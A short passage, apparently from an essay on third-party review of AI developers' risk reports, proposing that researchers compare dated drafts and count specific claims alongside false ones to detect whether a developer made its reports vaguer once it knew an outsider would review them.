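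Researchers could also compare drafts of a developer's risk report, if the developer dated them and recorded when it learned that an outsider would review the report. If the claims became more modest at that point, before the reviewer had asked anything, deterrence would be a likely explanation. Researchers would have to count the specific claims as well as the false ones, because a report with half as many errors is no improvement if the developer removed half of the statements that anyone could check.
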